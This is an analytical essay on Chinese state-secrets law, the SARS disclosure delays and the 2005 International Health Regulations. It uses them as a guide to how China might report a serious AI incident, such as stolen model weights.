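# Epidemic secrecy in SARS and COVID-19 as a guide to how China would disclose an AI emergency

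## Who may tell whom: secrecy rules and the steps before foreign notice

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002, and COVID-19 in the city of Wuhan in December 2019. Both times, Chinese doctors and officials knew they were dealing with a dangerous new disease before foreign governments did, and the news reached other countries later than it could have. The same delay could occur if a serious artificial intelligence (AI) incident began in China.

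There is little direct evidence of how China would disclose an AI emergency, so people reason from epidemics, the closest thing to a track record. An outbreak can start in one building and cross borders within days, and the specialists who see it first have to persuade officials who may prefer to wait. Yang (2026) writes that SARS exposed the harm done by late reporting and by a political culture "uncomfortable with rapid disclosure", but also credits the Chinese leadership with a substantial effort at reform afterwards. Karson and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, drew on public health, nuclear weapons and cyber security to sketch a warning line between the two governments in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They point out that China's 2025 national emergency plan puts AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks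 and epidemics.

A serious AI incident is a sudden malfunction, misuse, theft or loss of control of an AI system that endangers life or property and needs an urgent large-scale response. This definition is close to Karson and Koh's, which excludes slow problems such as a gradual decline in a model's performance. An example would be thieves copying the weights of a leading Chinese model (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with enough computing power can run) and using the copies to break into hospital networks in several countries.

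### The State Secrets Law

Engineers and their managers would be the first to notice such a theft, and what they may repeat depends in part on the State Secrets Law. Article 2 of that law, the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests and that, after a legal procedure, only a limited group of people may know for a limited time. The subject areas in Article 13 include economic and social development and science and technology, as well as defence and diplomacy, and the national secrecy administration can add others. Every company and citizen has a duty to keep state secrets.

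The three grades of secrecy depend on how much a leak would harm national security and interests: extremely serious harm for top secret (*juemi*), serious harm for highly secret (*jimi*) and harm for secret (*mimi*). Unless other rules provide otherwise, information stays classified for at most 30, 20 and 10 years respectively. Some translators call the lower two grades "secret" and "confidential", so "secret" in a translated document may mean the middle grade or the bottom one.

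Many officials can classify information. In each government body, the staff who handle a matter propose a secrecy grade, and the head of the body, or someone the head appoints, approves it. Central and provincial bodies may use all three grades and city-level bodies the lower two, and they can authorise other organisations to classify as well. Under a rule included in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024), a lower office that believes only a superior may classify what it holds must first protect the information and then immediately ask the superior. In an unprecedented event, this rule probably matters more than the grades, because the information stays protected while the office waits for an answer.

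Officials who leak state secrets face disciplinary sanctions under the State Secrets Law and prison terms under the Criminal Law. *State Secrets: China's Legal Labyrinth*, a 2007 report by the advocacy group Human Rights in China, lists the prison terms. A leak inside the country brought up to three years if the circumstances were serious, and three to seven if they were especially serious. Giving secrets to anyone abroad normally brought five to ten years, and prosecutors did not have to show serious circumstances. A single top secret item was enough for ten years to life. In the most extreme cases, a court could impose the death penalty.

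An official who is unsure whether to classify information runs less risk by classifying it. Article 58 provides for sanctions against both officials who classify what they should have left open and those who fail to classify what they should have, if serious consequences follow. But the offences in the 2007 table all concern obtaining, holding or passing on secrets, and Human Rights in China found no way to seek review or appeal once a body had declared something secret.

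China's legislature passed the State Secrets Law in 1988 and revised it in 2010 and February 2024. Ross (2024) notes in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* that the latest revision passed after two readings, while most laws get three. The 2010 text allowed only bodies at city level and above, and those they authorise, to classify information, and it set maximum secrecy terms of 30, 20 and 10 years. The 2024 text, in force since 1 May 2024, expressly put secrecy work under the leadership of the Communist Party. It also added "work secrets" to the statute, which are information that is not a state secret but whose leak would have "certain adverse effects".

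The idea of a work secret predates 2024. Human Rights in China described it in 2007 as more or less the same as *neibu*, or internal, information, whose unauthorised disclosure was supposed to bring only administrative punishment. It also described a trial in which the court relied on a rule about internal material to hold that a handwritten account of police deployment was a state secret. The category's status and looseness are new. An October 2023 draft covered only material whose leak would hinder a body's normal work or harm national security or the public interest. The final Article 64 has a vaguer test and leaves the details to separate rules.

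How far the provision reaches beyond government offices is debatable. The Geopolitechs newsletter analysis *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* plays down the danger for companies and describes the provision as aimed mainly at government staff. That is only partly reassuring for an AI incident, because a regulator's staff are among the people who would have to pass on the news.

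Some of the 2024 changes favour openness. Bodies must now review their secrets every year, where the 2010 text required only periodic review, and the scope of secrecy must be necessary and reasonable. An implementing regulation in force since September 2024 also requires bodies with classification powers to draw up lists of state secrets, according to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024). These lists should help with routine material but will help less with an emergency that nobody thought to include.

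### Release authority

A release authority is the only body allowed to make a given kind of information public. In 2003 the release authority for epidemics was the Ministry of Health, or a body it authorised, under a 1996 regulation on public health secrecy. Until the ministry announced an outbreak, any doctor or journalist who reported on it risked punishment for leaking state secrets, as the political scientist Yanzhong Huang explains in a chapter of *Learning from SARS* (2004). The 1989 infectious diseases law required provincial governments to publish timely and accurate news of an epidemic, but only after the ministry had authorised them to do so.

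Chinese law defines a state secret partly by who may know it and for how long. A whole hospital may therefore lawfully know a fact that its staff may not repeat to outsiders. A nurse who treats the patients belongs to the group entitled to know, and so does the health official who reads the hospital's report. If the nurse tells a superior, the fact stays within that group, but telling a cousin or a reporter is a leak. Under Article 20 of the 2024 law, official publication itself counts as declassification. Repeating the same statement about a disease can therefore be an offence before publication and lawful afterwards, even on the same day.

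Wide local knowledge does not have that effect. In 1998 a court in Hunan province sentenced the labour activist Zhang Shanguang to ten years in prison after Zhang told a Radio Free Asia reporter about a protest and a kidnapping in one county. According to Human Rights in China, people in the area already knew about the kidnapping. The court still treated the kidnapping as secret because the police had not yet announced it.

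In 2003 the release authority could publish information but had no firm duty to do so. Tang (2013) acknowledged in *Learning From SARS*, an article in the state-run weekly *Beijing Review*, that before SARS no law or regulation compelled the government to inform the public in a health emergency. Such a duty would matter because Article 4 of the State Secrets Law requires officials to disclose whatever other laws and regulations oblige them to disclose. Later health laws have added duties but kept important announcements under central control. Under Article 4 of the National People's Congress' *Law on the Prevention and Treatment of Infectious Diseases* (2025), the health department needs approval from the State Council, China's cabinet, before it may publish a decision to apply the strictest class of control measures to a sudden disease of unknown cause.

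### Reporting upward, telling the public, telling foreigners

Chinese law distinguishes three acts that accusations of a "cover-up" often treat as one. The first is reporting upward, which the law requires. Health ministry measures gave hospitals two hours to report a suspected outbreak of unknown cause to the county disease control body, according to a summary from the years after SARS by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a United States government body. A doctor who does this has fully obeyed the law, even though nobody outside the system has learned of the outbreak. Chinese rules likewise require companies to report AI incidents to regulators.

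The release authority decides whether to tell the public, and Article 35 of the State Secrets Law also requires a body to carry out a secrecy review before it publishes. Even after a good report has gone up the hierarchy, the public may not be told for a long time. In January 2003 a team of experts in Guangdong wrote an internal report that confirmed the SARS outbreak, described the symptoms and set out rules for hospitals. Liu's *Regulating SARS in China* dates the report's public release to 11 February.

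Giving information to foreigners requires separate permission. Under Article 30 of the earlier secrets law, translated in Human Rights in China's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2010), a body that needed to share a state secret with foreigners had to get approval from a central or provincial department and sign a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. The 2024 text refers only to "relevant state regulations". Other rules cover unclassified information. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Information Control and Self-Censorship in the PRC and the Spread of SARS* (2003) cites 1992 press rules that required approval before anyone gave a foreign news agency information about China's government, economy, diplomacy, technology or military. Giving information to a domestic outlet required approval only if it was unclear whether the information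 touched on state secrets. The Criminal Law also punishes passing "intelligence" abroad. The Supreme People's Court has defined "intelligence" as matters that involve national security and interests and are not public, or should not be.

An engineer at an AI company who wanted to warn a colleague in California would thus have to be sure of much more than whether a document carried a secrecy stamp. The commission argued in 2003 that this kind of uncertainty had silenced people in Guangdong. It cited Wan Yanhai, a doctor whom the authorities detained in August 2002 for disclosing a government report on the spread of AIDS and released almost a month later, after he signed a confession. The legal risk it described was real, but the commission only inferred that Guangdong's doctors and reporters had Wan in mind, and it offered no testimony from them.

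In an epidemic, the most important foreign recipient of notice is often the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency. WHO collects outbreak reports from its member states and passes warnings on to the others. A binding treaty, the International Health Regulations (IHR), requires member states to notify WHO of certain events. A government can notify WHO confidentially without telling its own citizens. It can also announce an outbreak at home without notifying WHO, in which case foreign governments learn of it from the news.

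All these restrictions bind people below the central government. The central government can authorise a disclosure or publish the facts itself, and publication ends the secrecy. Nothing in the State Secrets Law would stop it from telephoning Washington an hour after hearing of a stolen model. The law helps to explain why news moves slowly or sideways before it reaches the central government, and why it does not leak on the way, but it explains much less about what happens after that.

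### Three delays

It therefore makes sense to time the stages separately. In the earlier example of the stolen model, with invented dates, an engineer discovers on day 0 that someone has copied the weights. The company hopes to contain the loss, so it doesn't tell the city government until day 4. The news reaches the central government on day 6, and Beijing informs Washington on day 15. By day 3 the company's engineers have worked out how to recognise the stolen copies on a network, but that technical description does not go abroad until day 24.

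| Delay | Starts with | Ends with | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal delay | First detection by a doctor, laboratory or company | Knowledge in the central government | 6 days |
| Notification delay | Knowledge in the central government | Notice to a foreign government or international body | 9 days |
| Data delay | Existence of technical data that others could act on | Release of the data abroad | 21 days |

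The internal delay and the notification delay add up to the 15 days that Washington waited. The data delay overlaps with both and can continue after they end. In the example, foreign hospitals could know of the threat on day 15 but be unable to detect it for another nine days. In an epidemic, the equivalent data is the virus's genome sequence, which laboratories use to design tests.

The delays also have different remedies. Better detection or less fear among local officials shortens the internal delay. A hotline between capitals may shorten the notification delay if leaders are willing to use it, but it doesn't shorten the internal delay, because a government cannot pass on what it has not heard. The data delay depends on who controls the laboratory or company that holds the data.

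These three delays can be measured for SARS, the H7N9 bird flu outbreak of 2013 and COVID-19. The hardest date to establish is usually the day the central government learned of the outbreak, because the documents that would show it may be state secrets. An earlier date makes the internal delay shorter and the notification delay longer, and a later date does the reverse. Either change shifts much of the blame from one stage to the other, but the total time other countries waited stays the same.

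## SARS, November 2002 to April 2003

SARS killed 774 of the roughly 8,100 people who caught it worldwide. About 5,300 of them were in mainland China, where 349 died, according to the Ministry of Health count that Huang uses. Liu gives 329 deaths by June 2003, which is probably too low. The disease spread for almost three months before officials announced it, and the government understated the outbreak for more than two months after that.

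### Guangdong, November to February

The earliest known patient fell ill on 16 November 2002 in Foshan, a city near Guangdong's capital, Guangzhou. Nobody recognised a new disease that day. WHO established the date later, and Liu could not determine which hospital had admitted the patient. According to Huang, health workers in the province noticed a "strange disease" around mid-December. It is fairer to measure how long the news took to emerge from then.

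On 2 January 2003 a team of experts went to Heyuan, another city with cases, and concluded that a virus was the cause. A doctor in Guangzhou who was treating a patient from Heyuan also reported the disease to the local anti-epidemic station. Huang infers that the news then passed through the provincial health bureau to the Ministry of Health, because a ministry team reached Guangzhou on 20 January. Up to this point the internal reporting worked reasonably well. But when people in Heyuan were buying up antibiotics, the local press told them that the unknown virus was a rumour and that changes in the weather had weakened their immune systems, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC).

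Ministry and provincial experts next investigated cases in the city of Zhongshan and wrote a report. According to Huang, the report went to the provincial health bureau on 27 January marked "top secret", and for three days no official authorized to open it was available. The bureau then sent a bulletin to hospitals, but most health workers were away for the Chinese New Year.

The evidence for the story of the unopened report is thin. ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS* also tells it, but both versions appear to go back to John Pomfret of *The Washington Post*, who relied on medical informants. A select committee of the Hong Kong Legislative Council found that Guangdong's health bureau had issued a notice with an investigation report attached on 23 January, four days before the sealed document supposedly arrived. There may have been two documents, or one of the dates may be wrong. If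 the bureau was already circulating the findings on the 23rd, the three lost days did little harm.

The report's secrecy grade is also uncertain. Pomfret and Huang call it top secret, while Liu calls it an internal report. It was probably highly secret, the middle grade, because the regulation on serious epidemics prescribed that grade and English writers use the names of the grades loosely. The practical effect was the same under any of these labels. Huang writes that the classification barred Guangdong's health officials from discussing the findings with other provinces or with Hong Kong.

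On 8 February people in Guangzhou began sending each other a text message about a fatal flu in the city. Kalagas, in *Healthy mind, healthy body*, cites a count of 40 million such messages that day and 45 million two days later. Shops ran out of antibiotics and of vinegar, whose fumes people hoped would clean the air. On 11 February provincial health officials announced 305 cases and five deaths at a press conference. A reporter asked why the announcement had taken nearly three months. The head of the provincial health department replied that 305 cases were not very many, and that the information was being released now only because the disease had caused panic.

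WHO learned of the outbreak in the same few days, but accounts differ on how. Huang writes that the ministry informed WHO around 7 February. According to Kalagas, WHO first heard from a former employee's son, who emailed about a fatal illness that the authorities would not let anyone report. The usual date for that email is 10 February. Liu gives 11 February as the date of Guangdong's first official report to WHO. Because Huang's date is approximate, 11 February is the safest date for official notice, with 7 February as the earliest possibility.

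Guangdong did not notify Hong Kong, a Chinese territory with its own government and health service. On 10 February, at least six Hong Kong newspapers reported the outbreak, and Tse Lai-yin of the territory's Department of Health telephoned health officials in Guangdong. She could not reach anyone, so she faxed a letter asking how many people were ill, what their symptoms were and what was causing the illness, but got no reply. The two sides had an arrangement for reporting diseases to each other, but Beijing had approved it only for cholera, malaria, viral hepatitis and HIV/AIDS. Tse's director, Margaret Chan, eventually reached an official at the ministry in Beijing, who promised to look into the matter. Meanwhile, two microbiologists from the University of Hong Kong travelled to Guangzhou, arriving on 11 February. They met the head of a respiratory research centre and collected samples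 from patients.

### From a Hong Kong hotel to Beijing

The openness lasted 12 days. Some newspapers began to question how officials had handled the outbreak, and on 23 February the provincial propaganda bureau stopped all reporting on it.

By then the virus had left the mainland. Liu Jianlun, a 64-year-old medical professor from Guangdong who had treated SARS patients, checked into the Metropole Hotel in Hong Kong on 21 February with a fever and a dry cough. At least 16 people staying there caught the disease, and they carried it to Vancouver, Toronto, Singapore and Hanoi. Liu died on 4 March. Hong Kong eventually had 1,755 cases and 299 deaths.

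Chenglin Liu, a legal scholar, writes that the professor warned staff at Kwong Wah Hospital that he was highly contagious, and that they ignored him. But the legislators' inquiry heard that he had told Hong Kong doctors he did not have the disease, as Benitez reported in *'Patient zero' believed he did not have Sars, inquiry told*. The hospital's staff had an interest in that version, but Liu's account is also open to doubt. He blames the failure to isolate the professor for infections among 70 hospital workers and 17 students, whereas the Legislative Council found that Kwong Wah came through the epidemic unscathed. The council thought one reason was that some staff had already heard about the Guangdong outbreak and were on their guard. This is about the best evidence there is of how much an early warning would have helped, although these staff had only hearsay to go on.

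The infections at the hotel came ten days after the press conference. By then, any foreign government could have read that Guangdong had 305 cases of an unexplained pneumonia, but it could not easily have learned that the outbreak was still dangerous. Guangdong's officials said that the peak was over, and when a reporter asked whether Hong Kong should restrict travel, one of them replied that Hong Kong had no such disease. They did disclose that nearly a third of the patients were health workers. The Legislative Council criticised Hong Kong's hospital managers for not acting on this, and the health department for missing more than ten local press reports in January. Still, the episode shows that prompt notification is of limited use if the notice is reassuring.

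Doctors in northern China knew even less. A woman from Shanxi province, whom Liu calls Ms Xu, fell ill on her way home from a business trip to Guangzhou. The doctors who treated her in the provincial capital had not heard of the outbreak. Around the end of February she entered the army's 301 Hospital in Beijing, one of the best in the country, but doctors there could not identify the disease either. At least 12 health workers and patients in two military hospitals reportedly caught it from her.

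The National People's Congress, China's legislature, met in Beijing from 5 to 18 March to install a new government. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at the 301 Hospital, later said that medical staff at the city's military hospitals were briefed on SARS early that month and ordered to keep quiet so as not to disturb the meeting. WHO issued a global warning on 15 March, and the authorities barred Chinese media from reporting it. ChinaFile quotes WHO's Henk Bekedam as saying, "Beijing lost the entire month of March".

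A WHO team arrived in late March (Huang's account implies both the 22nd and the 25th) and had to wait until 2 April for permission to enter Guangdong. That day, WHO advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and Guangdong, according to the timeline in the SARS Expert Committee's *SARS in Hong Kong*. Also on 2 April, Premier Wen Jiabao chaired a cabinet meeting that declared SARS under effective control, based on a health ministry briefing. On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that Beijing had 12 cases and three deaths, and that China was safe "with or without a mask".

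Jiang knew that the figure was wrong. A close friend had caught SARS at the 301 Hospital, and Jiang's own enquiries had found 146 patients in three military hospitals. On 3 or 4 April he wrote to China Central Television and to Phoenix, a Hong Kong station. Neither used the letter, but *Time* magazine published his findings online within a week. WHO experts first entered Beijing's military hospitals on 9 April. They did not see everything because, according to ChinaFile, SARS patients were driven around the city in taxis and buses during the visit. On 20 April the leadership dismissed Zhang and the mayor of Beijing, Meng Xuenong, and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body, demanded accurate and timely reporting.

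### The 1996 regulation and Article 23

Guangdong officials said they had been legally obliged to withhold the news from Hong Kong because infectious diseases were state secrets, according to both Human Rights in China and Kalagas. They seem to have meant the 1996 regulation that put the Ministry of Health in charge of announcing epidemics. The ministry and the state secrecy bureau issued it jointly on 23 January that year, and ChinaFile quotes it as classifying "highest level infectious diseases" as highly secret from the first occurrence until the day of the announcement.

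SARS did not fit this rule as neatly as the officials implied, because nobody had yet assigned the new disease to any level. Huang reads the regulation as covering any infectious disease, and Kalagas describes a general presumption that information stayed secret until the government clearly said otherwise, even for diseases the ministry had not yet listed. The regulation may also no longer have been in force. Chinese officials reportedly told the United Nations Development Programme that it had lost its validity in 2001, but Human Rights in China could not confirm this or find the text of any 2001 rule. If the officials were right, Guangdong was following a regulation that was no longer in force. A separate ministry notice from November 1989 forbade individuals to give epidemic information to foreign media, and Liu treats it as still valid in 2005.

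The infectious diseases law also favoured secrecy. The legislature adopted it on 21 February 1989, according to the revised text, the National People's Congress' *Law on the Prevention and Control of Infectious Diseases* (2004). Article 23 made provincial governments wait for the ministry's authorisation before publishing, so a province without authorisation broke no duty by keeping quiet. The law's reporting duties covered only listed diseases, and atypical pneumonia, as doctors then called SARS, was not listed. The law allowed additions to the list but set no procedure for making them, and the government did not add SARS until mid-April.

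An official in Guangdong thus risked punishment for speaking and very little for staying silent. China also had no treaty duty at the time to report a disease like SARS to WHO.

### Did the law cause the silence?

The regulation kept a disease secret only until it was announced, so it can help explain the silence of January and early February, when Guangdong had findings that its neighbours needed. But officials announced the disease on 11 February, and the worst of the silence came afterwards. The order of 23 February came from a propaganda bureau and did not depend on the regulation. Read broadly, the regulation may also have kept each new case count secret until it was announced. Even so, this does not explain why Beijing's city government hid its numbers from the Party leadership, because secrecy law restricts what officials may tell outsiders and does not require them to deceive their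 superiors.

The 1996 regulation seems to have written down an existing practice more than it created a new one. When hepatitis A spread through Shanghai in early 1988, the city government concealed the outbreak until it was under control. Liu notes that scholars have called this the "black box" approach to disasters, in which the public learns of an emergency only after the government has dealt with it.

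Even so, the law had some effect of its own. It reserved the decision on disclosure for Beijing, so an official in Guangdong who wanted to answer Tse's fax had no clear authority to do so. It also gave superiors an easy way to punish people. In April 2003 an editor at the state news agency, Xinhua, passed on a Party paper about SARS without noticing a heading that banned publication. Kalagas describes the paper as a harmless summary of measures against the epidemic, but the editor was sacked and the head of news had to resign. CECC's *Freedom of the Press and the 2002-2003 SARS Outbreak* lists this case among several in which the authorities punished or blocked reporting on SARS during and after the official turn to openness. Fear of the law did not silence everyone, though, since the microbiologists from Hong Kong got their samples in Guangzhou within a day of deciding to go.

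Officials' concern for their careers explains the false figures better than secrecy law does. Huang argues that officials at all levels distorted their reports to superiors because they feared losing promotion over any mishap in their territory. Guangdong's leaders also worried that publicity would hurt the local economy. On this view, the cabinet's confident statement of 2 April was an honest mistake based on bad information.

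That is only partly convincing. It matches the version the Chinese press was allowed to print afterwards, in which, as CECC observed, local officials had failed and the central government came to the rescue. But the Ministry of Health, which is part of the central government, had known about the outbreak since January. Huang thinks it safe to assume that the minister told the vice premier responsible for health, though there is no document to prove it.

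The meeting of the National People's Congress explains much of the secrecy in March. Jiang's testimony about the briefing is direct evidence of this, and the propaganda bureau issued its order ten days before the session opened. But officials in Guangdong had kept quiet for weeks before that, and Zhang gave his false figures 16 days after the session closed.

Huang's broader explanation is "fragmented authoritarianism", a political science model in which authority below the very top of the Chinese system is split among bodies that must bargain with one another, so decisions stall until someone senior steps in. The Ministry of Health had little bargaining power. Provincial governments controlled the staff and budgets of their own health bureaus and could treat the ministry's documents as mere guidance. Beijing's city government turned down the ministry's help.

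Divided authority also slowed the research. Only the national disease control centre could legally hold samples of the virus, but it had to negotiate with local offices to get them. Its chief virologist examined two samples and wrongly announced on 18 February that the cause was chlamydia, a bacterium. Yang finds that authority was still divided by territory when COVID-19 appeared.

The army was the extreme case. It ran 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals, and the Ministry of Health's *中华人民共和国传染病防治法实施办法* (1991), the rules for implementing the infectious diseases law, put disease control in the armed forces under the army's own health department. Military hospitals withheld their SARS figures from the ministry until mid-April, so Zhang may not have known the true total when he announced 12 cases. But if Jiang was right that the ministry had told hospital officials in March to keep Beijing's cases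 quiet, Zhang can hardly have believed that 12 was the full count.

Some of the failure came from ignorance. Doctors did not know what caused the disease or exactly how it spread, and Canada, with no comparable secrecy, also struggled to control it. Huang writes that the secret report from Guangdong did not mention signs that the disease was highly contagious or call for rigorous precautions. The Legislative Council says the report contained detailed information on infection control, and Liu says it set out rules for hospitals. These accounts are compatible if the report listed hygiene measures without stressing how badly hospitals needed them. But health workers had seen the danger for themselves. At one hospital, a single patient infected more than 30 people, and the deputy director and an ambulance driver died.

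Ignorance and the secrecy rules together can explain most of what went wrong up to 11 February. Neither explains why officials stopped the news again on 23 February or understated Beijing's cases in April. The political calendar, officials' careers and the army's separate system matter much more for that period, when officials mostly used the secrecy rules as an excuse.

### The delays, and what ended them

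| Delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal delay | Mid-December: health workers notice a strange disease | 20 January: ministry team in Guangzhou | About 36 days |
| Notification delay | 20 January | 11 February: official report to WHO | 22 days (18 on Huang's date) |
| Data delay | 23 or 27 January: Guangdong's investigation report | 2 April: WHO experts enter Guangdong | 65 to 69 days |

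The ministry must have heard of the outbreak before its team arrived on 20 January, so the true internal delay was probably a little shorter and the notification delay a little longer. The internal delay would be 65 days if counted from the first patient's illness in November, but for the first month nobody had recognised anything to report.

The data delay is the most debatable of the three. Liu dates the public release of the investigation report to 11 February, which would cut the delay to 15 to 19 days. But his source is a copy posted on a Chinese website, and the Legislative Council found that the report was not publicly available and that Hong Kong's health officials did not know of it. Huang adds that the government shared little with WHO until early April. The longer figure therefore better reflects when foreign experts could examine the evidence.

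Pressure, rather than routine reporting, ended the silence both times. In February it came from text messages and panic buying, as Guangdong's own health chief admitted. In April most of it came from abroad. *The Wall Street Journal* published an editorial urging other countries to suspend travel links with China, and two days later the cabinet held its first meeting on SARS. WHO's travel advice followed the same day, and then Jiang's letter made the official figures impossible to defend.

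Jiang was unusually well placed to write it. He was a Party member and had been director of surgery at the hospital where Deng Xiaoping spent his last days. CECC had argued that in China only people with political standing or powerful patrons could criticise the government with some safety. Zhu Chunwu, an infectious disease specialist and former classmate of Jiang's, told reporters that hundreds of people might have had more accurate information than Jiang. Zhu said he should have spoken out himself, and that he was afraid he would not be able to in future either.

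## The International Health Regulations of 2005 and what they require

China broke no treaty when it concealed the SARS outbreak. The International Health Regulations then in force dated from 1969, and in 2003 they required governments to notify WHO only of cholera, plague and yellow fever. The version that WHO's member states adopted in 2005 covers any event that could spread disease across borders, whatever its cause. It would apply today to an outbreak like Guangdong's and to an AI incident that led to the release of a pathogen, but not to the theft of a model.

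### Sovereignty and the old rules

The legal scholar David Fidler, in *China Confronts Public Health's 'New World Order'* (2004), looked for another duty that China might have broken and found none. WHO's constitution commits members to little more than paying contributions and filing certain general reports. Customary international law binds states only where they consistently follow a practice and believe the law requires it. Governments had ignored their disease treaties so often that no such practice existed. Fidler also considered an analogy with pollution, since some environmental lawyers hold that a state must control sources of serious harm to its neighbours. He rejected it, partly because it was unclear what would count as a breach. Guangdong, for instance, did act against the disease, though in secret.

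Fidler's larger argument is about sovereignty. Under what he calls the Westphalian model, a government has supreme power over events on its own territory and owes other states only what it has agreed to. China acted on that model in 2003 but had to retreat because people outside the government were giving WHO information. In 2001, the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, had approved the use of such unofficial sources. On 10 February 2003, WHO received the email from a former employee's son, and ProMED-mail, an online alert service for infectious diseases, carried a request for information. WHO first approached Beijing about Guangdong that same day. Fidler concluded that governments lose their reason to hide outbreaks once concealment is sure to fail quickly.

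The SARS outbreak supports only part of this. Leaks did end the silence, but only after about two months. An official who expects a secret to last that long may still think it worth keeping, especially if the outbreak might die out first.

In 1995 the World Health Assembly called for a revision of the Regulations, and participants in a WHO consultation that year already thought that wide media coverage made outbreaks impossible to hide. Governments still had no agreed text eight years later, but after SARS they settled one in about two years. They adopted it on 23 May 2005, and it took effect on 15 June 2007. SARS probably changed the speed of the revision more than its ideas, since WHO was already using unofficial reports before the outbreak.

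### From detection to notice

WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) require local health services to be able to spot illness or deaths above the expected level. An intermediate authority, such as a province, confirms their reports and passes urgent ones to the national government. Each country also has a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour and that sends WHO the official notice.

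| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Report unusual illness or deaths upward | Local health services | "Immediately" |
| Assess reports and pass on urgent ones | Intermediate level | "Immediately" |
| Assess urgent events | National government | 48 hours |
| Notify WHO | National IHR Focal Point | 24 hours after assessment |

A government has up to 72 hours after hearing of an urgent event to notify WHO. The Regulations set no limit in hours for internal reporting, which they require "immediately".

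If these limits had applied in 2003, starting when the health ministry's team reached Guangzhou on 20 January, WHO would have had notice by 23 January. That was 19 days before it received an official report and about four weeks before the infections at the Metropole Hotel.

The 48-hour limit on assessment is weaker than it looks because it appears in Annex 1, in a list of capacities that countries must build. They had five years to build them, with possible extensions of up to four more. The duty to notify is in Article 6, and its 24-hour deadline starts only after the assessment is done. A government that spent two weeks on an assessment would have fallen short of Annex 1, but it could argue that it had met the deadline in Article 6. WHO's (2023) compilation of proposed amendments shows that Russia and Malaysia, and in slightly different words India, New Zealand and the United States, wanted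 to add the 48-hour limit to Article 6, counted from when the Focal Point received the information. The amendments that governments adopted in 2024 did not include this change.

### The Annex 2 test

Governments decide what to notify by following a flow chart in Annex 2. They must report even one unusual case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS, without applying the chart's criteria. They must always apply the criteria to some other diseases, including cholera, pneumonic plague and yellow fever, so the diseases in the old rules no longer trigger notice automatically. They must also apply them to any other event of potential international concern, even if nobody knows its cause.

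The test has four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

A government that answers "yes" to any two of the main questions must notify WHO. Each main question comes with a few narrower ones, and a "yes" to any of those counts as a "yes" to the main question. For example, the impact is serious if the number of cases or deaths is large for the place and time, if the event could have a high impact (infections among health staff are one listed sign), or if the country needs outside help. An event with an unknown cause counts as unusual. A government with fewer than two "yes" answers may wait, but must reassess as more information comes in.

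By the end of January 2003, an unidentified disease was infecting hospital staff in Guangdong, so the outbreak would have met the test on the first two questions alone. The threshold is low, and a government does not need to know how a disease spreads before it notifies. But each government answers the questions for itself, and words like "serious" and "significant" give it some discretion. Under the fourth question, likely trade restrictions are a reason to notify, but they are often also a government's main reason for keeping quiet.

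### When a government reports little or nothing

Article 6 requires a government to keep sending WHO timely and accurate information after the first notice, including, where possible, laboratory results and the numbers of cases and deaths. Under Article 7, a government with evidence of an unexpected or unusual event that may amount to an international emergency must give WHO all relevant public health information, whatever the event's origin. This includes laboratory accidents and deliberate releases, which governments have extra reasons to hide. Article 8 allowed, but did not require, a government to consult WHO in confidence when it lacked the information to complete the Annex 2 test.

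Article 9 allows WHO to use reports from other sources, such as doctors, newspapers and online alerts. Before acting on a report, WHO must raise it with the government concerned and try to verify it. WHO may keep the source confidential only with good reason, so a Chinese doctor who wrote to it would have no guarantee of anonymity. Other governments must also tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, if infected travellers arrive in their territory.

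Under Article 10, a government has 24 hours to acknowledge or answer a WHO request for verification and to send whatever public health information it has. WHO must also offer to help assess the risk. If the government declines, the 2005 text allows WHO to share what it knows with other countries when the risk is large enough, taking the government's views into account.

Under Article 11, WHO normally uses a government's notification only to verify, assess and assist, and does not make it generally available to other countries until certain conditions are met, such as WHO confirming international spread or control measures looking unlikely to work. This confidentiality gives governments less to lose by notifying early. It also means that the notification delay can formally end while foreign health ministries still know nothing.

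Under Article 12, WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern. Such an emergency is an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The Director-General first consults the affected government. If they disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General consults an Emergency Committee of experts and then makes the final decision. The government can argue its case to the committee, but it cannot postpone the meeting or veto the result. The resulting recommendations, such as those on travel, are not binding and lapse after three months unless renewed.

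### Inspection, penalties and samples

Under the Regulations, WHO experts can assess an outbreak on site only if the country's government agrees. China could still lawfully make a WHO team wait for permission, as it did in 2003.

The regulations also contain no penalties. Article 56 requires governments in a dispute to negotiate, and they may agree to take the matter to the Director-General. Arbitration is compulsory only for countries that have chosen to accept it. A dispute between WHO and a member state goes to the World Health Assembly, where the member has a vote.

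Of the three delays, the Regulations do least about the data delay. They contain no clear duty to share virus samples or genome sequences. Article 46 asks governments to facilitate the transport of specimens, but "subject to national law", so a domestic secrecy or export rule can stop a shipment without breaching the Regulations. The articles on notification do not mention genetic sequences. A sequence could reasonably be read as a laboratory result under Article 6, or as relevant public health information under Article 7. But Article 6 asks for laboratory results only "where possible", and no court can overrule a government that reads the articles more narrowly.

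### Did reporting get faster?

Reporting got faster in the years around 2005, but it is hard to credit the Regulations with much of this. Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, timed 347 outbreaks from WHO's public list. The median time from an outbreak's start was 20 days to discovery and 32 days to public communication. After the new rules took effect in June 2007, an undiscovered outbreak was 84% more likely to be discovered on any given day than before (a hazard ratio of 1.84). The equivalent gain for public communication was 18%, which could be due to chance.

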